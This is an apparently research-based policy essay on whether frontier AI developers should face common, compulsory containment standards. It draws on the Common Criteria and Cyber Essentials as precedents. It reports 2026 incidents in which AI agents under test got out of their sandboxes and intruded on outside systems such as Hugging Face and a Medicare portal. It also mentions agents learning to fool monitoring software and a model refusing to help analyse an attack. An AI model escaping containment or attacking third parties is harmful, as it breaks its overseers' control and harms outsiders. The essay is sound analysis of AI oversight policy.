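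Shared tests are mainly the responsibility of a network of government AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members in 2024 included Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore and the United States, but not China. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. A best-practice document from the network can reduce such differences, but it cannot oblige a developer to submit a model or a government to act on a bad score. The common framework proposed in the Paris call would build on the network's work.

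Even when countries share the same tests, testers need access to the models. CNA reports that on 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving AISI early access to their models. While the block was in place, AISI could not have tested some of the most important models, however good its methods were. An agreement on methods therefore needs a promise that one government will not stop another from using them.

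The United States and China have not yet agreed on shared terms for their dialogue on AI. Axios reported that Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The channel could still be valuable, because a government that detects an attack by hundreds of agents may need to find out within hours whether another state ordered it. For that purpose, a working telephone line and someone who understands the message are more important than a common standard.

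| Initiative | Highest degree it aims at | Who takes part | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientists' letter** | Shared containment practices, with one binding rule for reporting | Scientists; no government has adopted it | Nothing yet |
| **Canada's board** | Shared tests | Undecided; Canada has approached the G7 | Undecided |
| **Paris call** | Shared tests | Six states, ten companies and civil-society groups | Nothing in the published commitments |
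| **Network of AI institutes** | Shared tests | Government institutes; China was not a founding member | Nothing |
| **US–China dialogue** | None stated; an exchange about incidents | Two governments | Political agreement |
| **EU AI Act** | One binding rule | EU member states | Fines and limits on sales |

Hassabis's plan to test foreign models before they enter the American market would extend one country's rule to others without asking them.

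A binding global rule is unlikely for now. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines" with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that American opposition would be an obstacle, and no such agreement exists as the deadline approaches. The United States does join narrower coalitions. In the San Francisco Declaration, the US, the UAE and eight other countries promised to protect sensitive AI technology and infrastructure, according to an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. The declaration aims to protect AI from others, so it does little for outsiders who need protection from AI agents.

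### What the Common Criteria show about mutual recognition

None of these initiatives mainly aims for mutual recognition, although that approach may suit governments that want to keep their own laws. It has a precedent in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. In 1998 Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to accept one another's certificates, and about 30 countries now take part.

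To get a certificate, a manufacturer describes what its product is supposed to protect and against whom. An approved laboratory then tests those claims, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work. The other members accept the result, so a manufacturer does not have to repeat the tests in every country. Members can rely on one another's certificates because they use the same test manual and periodically assess one another's certification bodies. A country may also accept certificates without issuing any, so governments without their own laboratories can take part.

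One weakness of a certificate is that it may rest on assumptions that don't hold where the product is used. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate at the fourth of seven levels of assurance. The requirements assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, conditions that few computers on the internet meet. Less than a year later the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor. The certificate was true, but it did not address dangers that many buyers faced. A certified test environment for AI agents could fail in the same way if the certificate assumed a closed connection and, as in Anthropic's tests, nobody checked that it was closed.

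Members also found it hard to trust one another's results at the higher levels. Since a reform in 2014, they have generally accepted foreign certificates only up to the second level, unless the product meets requirements that several countries wrote together for its type. A smaller group of European countries accepted higher-level certificates for smart cards, because their laboratories had agreed in detail on how to attack the cards. Recognition thus depended on agreement about tests. The joint exercise on Meta's model suggests that the institutes have not yet reached such agreement for frontier AI.

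Certification is also slow. A certificate applies to a particular version of a product, and evaluations often take many months. Developers replace frontier models several times a year, and new tools can quickly make an existing model more dangerous. Mutual recognition would probably work better for test facilities than for models. A finding that a facility contains its agents properly would still be useful when the facility tested its next model, although inspectors would have to repeat their checks.

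If the US does not require containment certificates, no American authority will issue one for Australia to recognise. The EU, California and New York could start by accepting the same document from each developer, a safety and security framework written to satisfy the strictest of the three. That would save developers some effort, but it would also mean that all three jurisdictions accepted thresholds each company had set for itself.

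### Outside the signatory states

China is not a member of the Common Criteria arrangement and certifies security products under its own rules. Its position on AI standards is more mixed. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it opposed "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI and called for sharing AI technology under open-source terms. In 2025 it proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation. The Élysée's list of participants in November includes no Chinese official, so it is unclear whether China rejected the Paris call or was never asked to sign.

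Chinese researchers have found it easier to agree with their foreign colleagues. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU's AI Office, all taking part as individuals. The document calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including minimal access and the ability to interrupt them. This is promising groundwork for shared terms, but the main report describes itself as a research agenda, not a policy document.

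Openly released models are a harder problem than any government that doesn't take part. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it as an agent. The Paris call, for example, promises a shutdown mechanism. Mistral AI has signed it but also publishes open models, and it can switch off only the copies it runs itself.

Casper and Mindermann estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability measured. If that holds for hacking, a model as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could be freely available by July 2027. A containment standard would not bind a criminal who downloaded the model, and a careless user might not know the standard exists.

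Standards for the leading developers would still be useful. The documented intrusions of 2026 came from closed models being run by developers and testers, and a standard could have covered those runs without any agreement on open models. Developers of open models also control them until release. Casper and Mindermann recommend that developers test before release what someone could do by retraining the model for harm. They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. Countries could ask for both measures from any developer whose models their companies use, but a developer that gives its model away loses little revenue by refusing. After release, governments have to rely on the companies that host models and on better defences among potential victims, wherever the weights came from.

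## Should the standards be common and compulsory

The case for putting all frontier AI developers under one binding standard rests on five claims:

1. Similar failures happened at several developers, each working under its own rules.
2. The failures had causes in common, which a minimum standard would address.
3. Competition keeps a single company from adopting that minimum alone.
4. Good practice is settled enough to write down.
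5. Somebody can check whether a developer complies.

Shared causes and settled practice are reasons for all developers to follow the same rules. Competition is the reason to make those rules compulsory, since voluntary rules would be enough if companies adopted the minimum anyway. Being able to check compliance matters most for compulsory rules, because a law that nobody can check mainly burdens honest companies. Someone who accepts only some of these arguments may therefore support common rules that are voluntary, or compulsory rules that differ between companies.

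### One careless company or several

The record covers two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in detail, as well as AISI. The three organizations had different managers and test environments, and agents run by each of them acted against outsiders. The Indian Express editorial *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley* adds that OpenAI's agents tried to get information from dozens of institutions, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

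Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the Hugging Face breach the "responsibility of OpenAI management" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If OpenAI's management were the only problem, a court order against OpenAI would be enough, and other developers would need no new rule. Anthropic's cases count against that reading, since OpenAI's managers had nothing to do with them.

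An opinion column, Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), objects that tests exist to expose failures. When a crash-test dummy goes through the windshield, engineers redesign the restraints and nobody outlaws cars. That is true, but carmakers run their crash tests in closed halls, whereas in July an AI system being tested got out of its test environment and hit someone else's systems. A containment standard would mostly regulate the test environment.

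A better objection is that the sample is biased. The known cases come mainly from organisations that searched their own records and published what they found. A developer with a clean record may be careful, or it may never have looked. The incidents of 2026 therefore show that the problem is not peculiar to OpenAI, but they can't show how common it is. Someone who doubts that it is common can still support requiring every developer to search its logs, since that is the only way to find out.

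### LeCun's leaky sandboxes

Yann LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, "were leaky and horribly designed". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, belongs to a different camp but gives a similar explanation. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she objects that words like "rogue" keep people from distinguishing autonomy from "faulty reward functions", the scoring rules that steer a model's behaviour.

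Both are correcting talk of machines escaping human control. The diagnosis is compatible with a minimum standard, since standards exist to prevent known failures, but it counts against a general slowdown, because a company with insecure sandboxes would still have them if it worked more slowly.

LeCun's description also fits the Hugging Face breach better than the Medicare portal breach, where nobody had put the agent in a sandbox for hackers.

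The claim that the incidents had common causes is hard to defend. Checking the internet connection would have stopped Anthropic's intrusions but not AISI's, where the connection was open on purpose. A list of permitted addresses would probably have protected the strangers whom AISI's agents approached. It might not have protected the Medicare portal, because an agent researching medical spending in Australia would have had good reason to have the portal on its list. At Hugging Face, the agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about.

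The only measure relevant to all four cases is having someone watch the agents while they work, with the authority to stop them. OpenAI staff noticed the activity in May, but it continued. A minimum standard covering only network settings would therefore have missed about half the problem. Even if the causes are too different for any shared minimum, there is still a case for common incident reports, because developers can learn from one another's failures even when those failures differ.

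### What Cyber Essentials can prove

Evidence can partly answer whether a minimum standard reduces harm, and Britain has had one, Cyber Essentials, since June 2014. The certificate covers five areas of basic computer security: firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. An organisation assesses itself for the basic certificate, and a certification body reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus also requires a tester to examine the organisation's systems.

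The most quoted result comes from insurance claims. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the British technology ministry, found that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same policy. Ministers later used a figure of 92 per cent. In the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said the government had always believed in the scheme and "can now prove" that it works.

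The comparison cannot prove that certification reduces claims. If careful organisations made one claim per hundred policies each year, careless ones made five, and only the careful ones got certified, the certified group would make 80 per cent fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect. Comparing only organisations with the same insurance policy does not remove this difference, because they can still differ in size, industry and habits. DSIT found that users of the scheme thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without it, which is some reason to suspect such a difference.

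The ministry's evaluation has other evidence, some of it closer to an experiment:

| Evidence | Comparison | Result | What it fails to control for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insurance claims, 2022** | Certified and uncertified holders of the same policy | 80% fewer claims | Careful organisations may be likelier to certify |
| **200 vulnerabilities, analysed in 2015** | With and without the five controls | Controls mitigated 99%; without them, none were mitigated | Whether real organisations keep the controls working |
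| **20 small and medium-sized firms, studied in 2019** | 137 vulnerabilities found in at least one firm | 69% mitigated, 29% partly | A very small sample, and no count of actual attacks |
| **Surveys, 2023** | 606 current or former users; 516 organisations never certified | 96% and 94% say they take security seriously | Self-reporting; the evaluators could not match the two groups |
| **Supply chains, 2023** | None; users gave their impressions | 8% noticed fewer incidents, 35% did not, 57% could not say | Everything else that changed in the meantime |

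The technical studies are the strongest evidence that the controls work, and the insurance figures are at least consistent with them. Neither isolates the effect of a certificate. Clark also said that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified are known to have fewer incidents through those suppliers, but only 8 per cent in the survey had noticed a reduction.

The figures are more informative about compulsion. The most common main reason users gave for first getting certified was that a contract required it (35 per cent). This is because the government demands the certificate from many of its suppliers. Only 16 per cent mainly wanted better security. Monthly certifications rose from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024, but The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1 per cent of eligible organisations held a certificate after ten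 years. The scheme spread mainly where customers required it. Governments that buy frontier models could likewise require certification in their contracts before they pass any law.

The evidence has two limits when applied to AI. Cyber Essentials protects the certified organisation from common attacks, but a containment standard has to protect everyone else from that organisation. There are also far too few frontier developers for a useful comparison of insurance claims.

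A developer could instead count intrusions per test run before and after adopting the standard. Anthropic found six in 141,006 runs. If nothing had changed and each run were independent, the chance of finding none in another 141,006 would be about 1 in 400. But four of the six runs involved the same model and the same target. Counting those four as one event is fairer, which leaves three independent events and raises the chance to about 1 in 20. A year without intrusions at one company would be encouraging but not conclusive, and a newer model might behave differently regardless of the standard.

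### Whether a careful company can act alone

The argument for compulsion depends mostly on the claim about competition. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, gave that claim some support in August when he described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He meant this as good news for customers, but a company that stops to rebuild its test environment in such a market will see several rival models come out before it has finished.

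Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the breach, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, no extra security followed. This is one side's account, from people who spoke anonymously. It shows pressure to meet a release date, but that pressure may come from investors or a manager's own plan as easily as from rivals.

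Townhall counters that the large developers "could slow themselves down anytime they want". OpenAI did so in 2026, after the breach. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and slowed its wider development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI and Anthropic each later held back a model, and OpenAI now pays for costly monitoring that no law requires.

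These pauses refute the strict form of the claim, since a single company can adopt expensive safeguards alone, and at least one has. A weaker version fits the evidence better. OpenAI faced fierce competition both before and after July, but it paused only after its agents had broken into another company and the whole industry knew. By then caution also protected its reputation and its position with investigators. A minimum standard is needed most in the months before an accident, when caution brings no such reward. The pauses also came fairly close together, so each company lost less ground to the other by pausing.

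How long the safeguards will last is uncertain, since each company can change its own rules. If the largest developers keep their safeguards for years without a law, the claim about competition will look wrong, and a common voluntary standard would be enough for them. A legal requirement would then matter mainly for companies that would not have paused. The record provides little evidence about those companies, because it comes largely from the two that did pause.

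### Antitrust law and Ferguson's moat

If companies find it hard to act alone, they might agree to act together. But the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warn that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing exemptions would protect it only partly. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

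Dario Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October the companies were seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He thinks the companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to the Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

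His suspicion of the exemption has support across party lines. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says that real safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, has offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq describes that as a good model for sharing incident reports and information about flaws.

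Mondaq considers agreements on release dates, deployment conditions and technical standards riskier under antitrust law, since they can affect what companies sell and when. Official guidance would give only limited protection, because it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether existing law is enough or companies need clearer guidance.

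An act of Congress would avoid most of this trouble. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another, so they need no exemption. Ferguson's suspicion of the exemption therefore counts against letting the industry set its own pace and, if anything, favours a rule made by a public authority.

His worry about barriers to entry applies to any binding rule, whoever makes it. Townhall explains that compliance has fixed costs, which OpenAI can absorb and "three guys in a garage cannot". Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects in similar terms to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cyber Essentials gives the worry some support. About 31 per cent of Britain's large private businesses hold the certificate, compared with 0.2 per cent of those with fewer than ten staff, and small organisations complained about the cost and expertise required. Part of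 that gap must reflect differences in need, since businesses such as corner shops seldom bid for government contracts.

California and New York deal with the problem by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less. That protects small companies, but it may not work for long. Ferguson thinks the cost of building a competitive model is falling. If he is right, more small companies will have models that can break into other people's systems, and legislators will have to choose between burdening new entrants and leaving dangerous tests unregulated. A rule based on what developers do would be easier to defend than one based on revenue. Under such a rule, a small company that never runs hacking tests or gives a capable agent free access to the internet would have little to comply with.

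### Rules that age and rules that share a blind spot

The ten American practices and the overlap between company policies suggest that some good practice is ready to be written down, and EFF thinks most of it is already part of ordinary security. A common objection is that fixed rules go out of date faster than models do. AISI prefers voluntary best practice and Anthropic has retreated from fixed lists of controls, which lends the objection weight because both know the difficulty first-hand.

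But old rules also apply when legislators do nothing. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare American technology policy to software full of hasty patches, where each shortcut makes the next change harder. When Congress passes no law suited to a technology, officials stretch laws written for something else, as they did with export controls in June. A containment rule from 2026 might look dated by 2028, but it would fit AI agents better than a law designed for physical goods. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency.

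Rules can also change on a schedule. The body behind Cyber Essentials reviews the controls on a rolling twelve-month basis, while the five areas stay the same. Keeping up is a burden for certified organisations, several of which said that renewal gets harder every year. The Indian Express editorial also calls for mechanisms that governments can strengthen "as capabilities grow".

Some parts of a standard go out of date faster than others. A list of network settings may be obsolete in a year, while a duty to keep agents out of systems they don't have the owner's permission to enter will apply for as long as there are agents. Legislators can make that duty compulsory and leave the method to each developer, even if practice is not settled enough for detailed rules.

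Uniform safeguards also give every developer the same blind spots, and updating the safeguards does not fix this. The best example is AISI, which has some of the most experienced testers anywhere but assumed in July that models with alignment training would leave third parties alone. If AISI had written a binding standard in June, every developer might have been following that assumption by August.

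A Townhall column gives another example. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude, the model refused to help, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead. The columnist blames the kind of rules that Anthropic wants for everyone. That is a stretch, because the refusal came from Anthropic's own safeguards and no common standard existed. But the episode does show the value of variety. If every available model had followed the same refusal rule, none would have helped Hugging Face analyse the attack.

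Common rules could give every developer the same blind spots. This objection doesn't apply to compulsory rules that differ between developers, and it is strongest against standards that prescribe a mechanism. If all developers used the same monitoring software, an agent that learned to fool it at one company could fool it everywhere. A standard can instead prescribe a result, for instance that staff must be able to stop any agent within a minute, and let companies achieve it in different ways. Shared incident reports also help, because they let every developer correct a common blind spot after the first accident.

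### Whether anyone can check

Containment is easier to check than most duties, but evidence from Cyber Essentials suggests that the quality of the check matters. Buyers estimated that they spend 264 minutes on average vetting the security of an uncertified supplier. They estimated that a self-assessed certificate saves 58 of those minutes and that an independently tested one saves 84, which is still only about a third. These estimates are rough, but they fit what some buyers said in interviews. One did not trust suppliers to do what they claimed in a self-assessment, and another accepted only the independently tested certificate.

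The scheme also has more than 900 assessors, who check things like passwords and updates. Very few people could do the equivalent work for frontier AI.

Access is another obstacle. Anthropic did not submit its Mythos 5.1 model to AISI before release, which Mondaq calls a first for a major model and a sign of the limits of voluntary testing. That reading is uncertain, because the American block on early access for AISI, since lifted, may have left Anthropic no choice. Either way, AISI had no right to see the model. A statute could give a national examiner that right over companies within its jurisdiction, and this argument for compulsion does not depend on competition.

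Even if nobody can reliably check compliance, a common standard is still useful to developers that want to follow it and to courts after an accident. But without reliable checks, a legal duty to comply before any accident happens would lose most of its value, because the developers that most need to be compelled could falsely claim to comply.

### The president's objection

All five claims could be true and a binding standard could still do more harm than good. This is roughly the US administration's position. President Trump is focused on beating China and calls warnings about AI a hoax, according to Mondaq. He objects mainly to making standards compulsory, and he signed the voluntary White House accord, which Cato also welcomed.

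The intrusions happened whether or not the warnings about human extinction are right, and LeCun, who has "zero concerns" about extinction, does not deny them. The argument from China is right that safeguards take time and computing power. But so do accidents, as OpenAI's pauses showed, and improvised government interventions, such as the export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline. A developer that knew the rules in advance might well lose less time than one that waits for the next emergency.

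Townhall adds that rules would not bind "Chinese military laboratories". GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* calls for Britain to act quickly but concedes that a British law might fail because the internet has no borders, and end up as "an added regulatory drag". This objection is stronger against a slowdown than against a containment rule. A slowdown loses much of its purpose if rivals ignore it and build the dangerous model anyway, but a containment rule protects Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents even if Chinese laboratories have no such rule.
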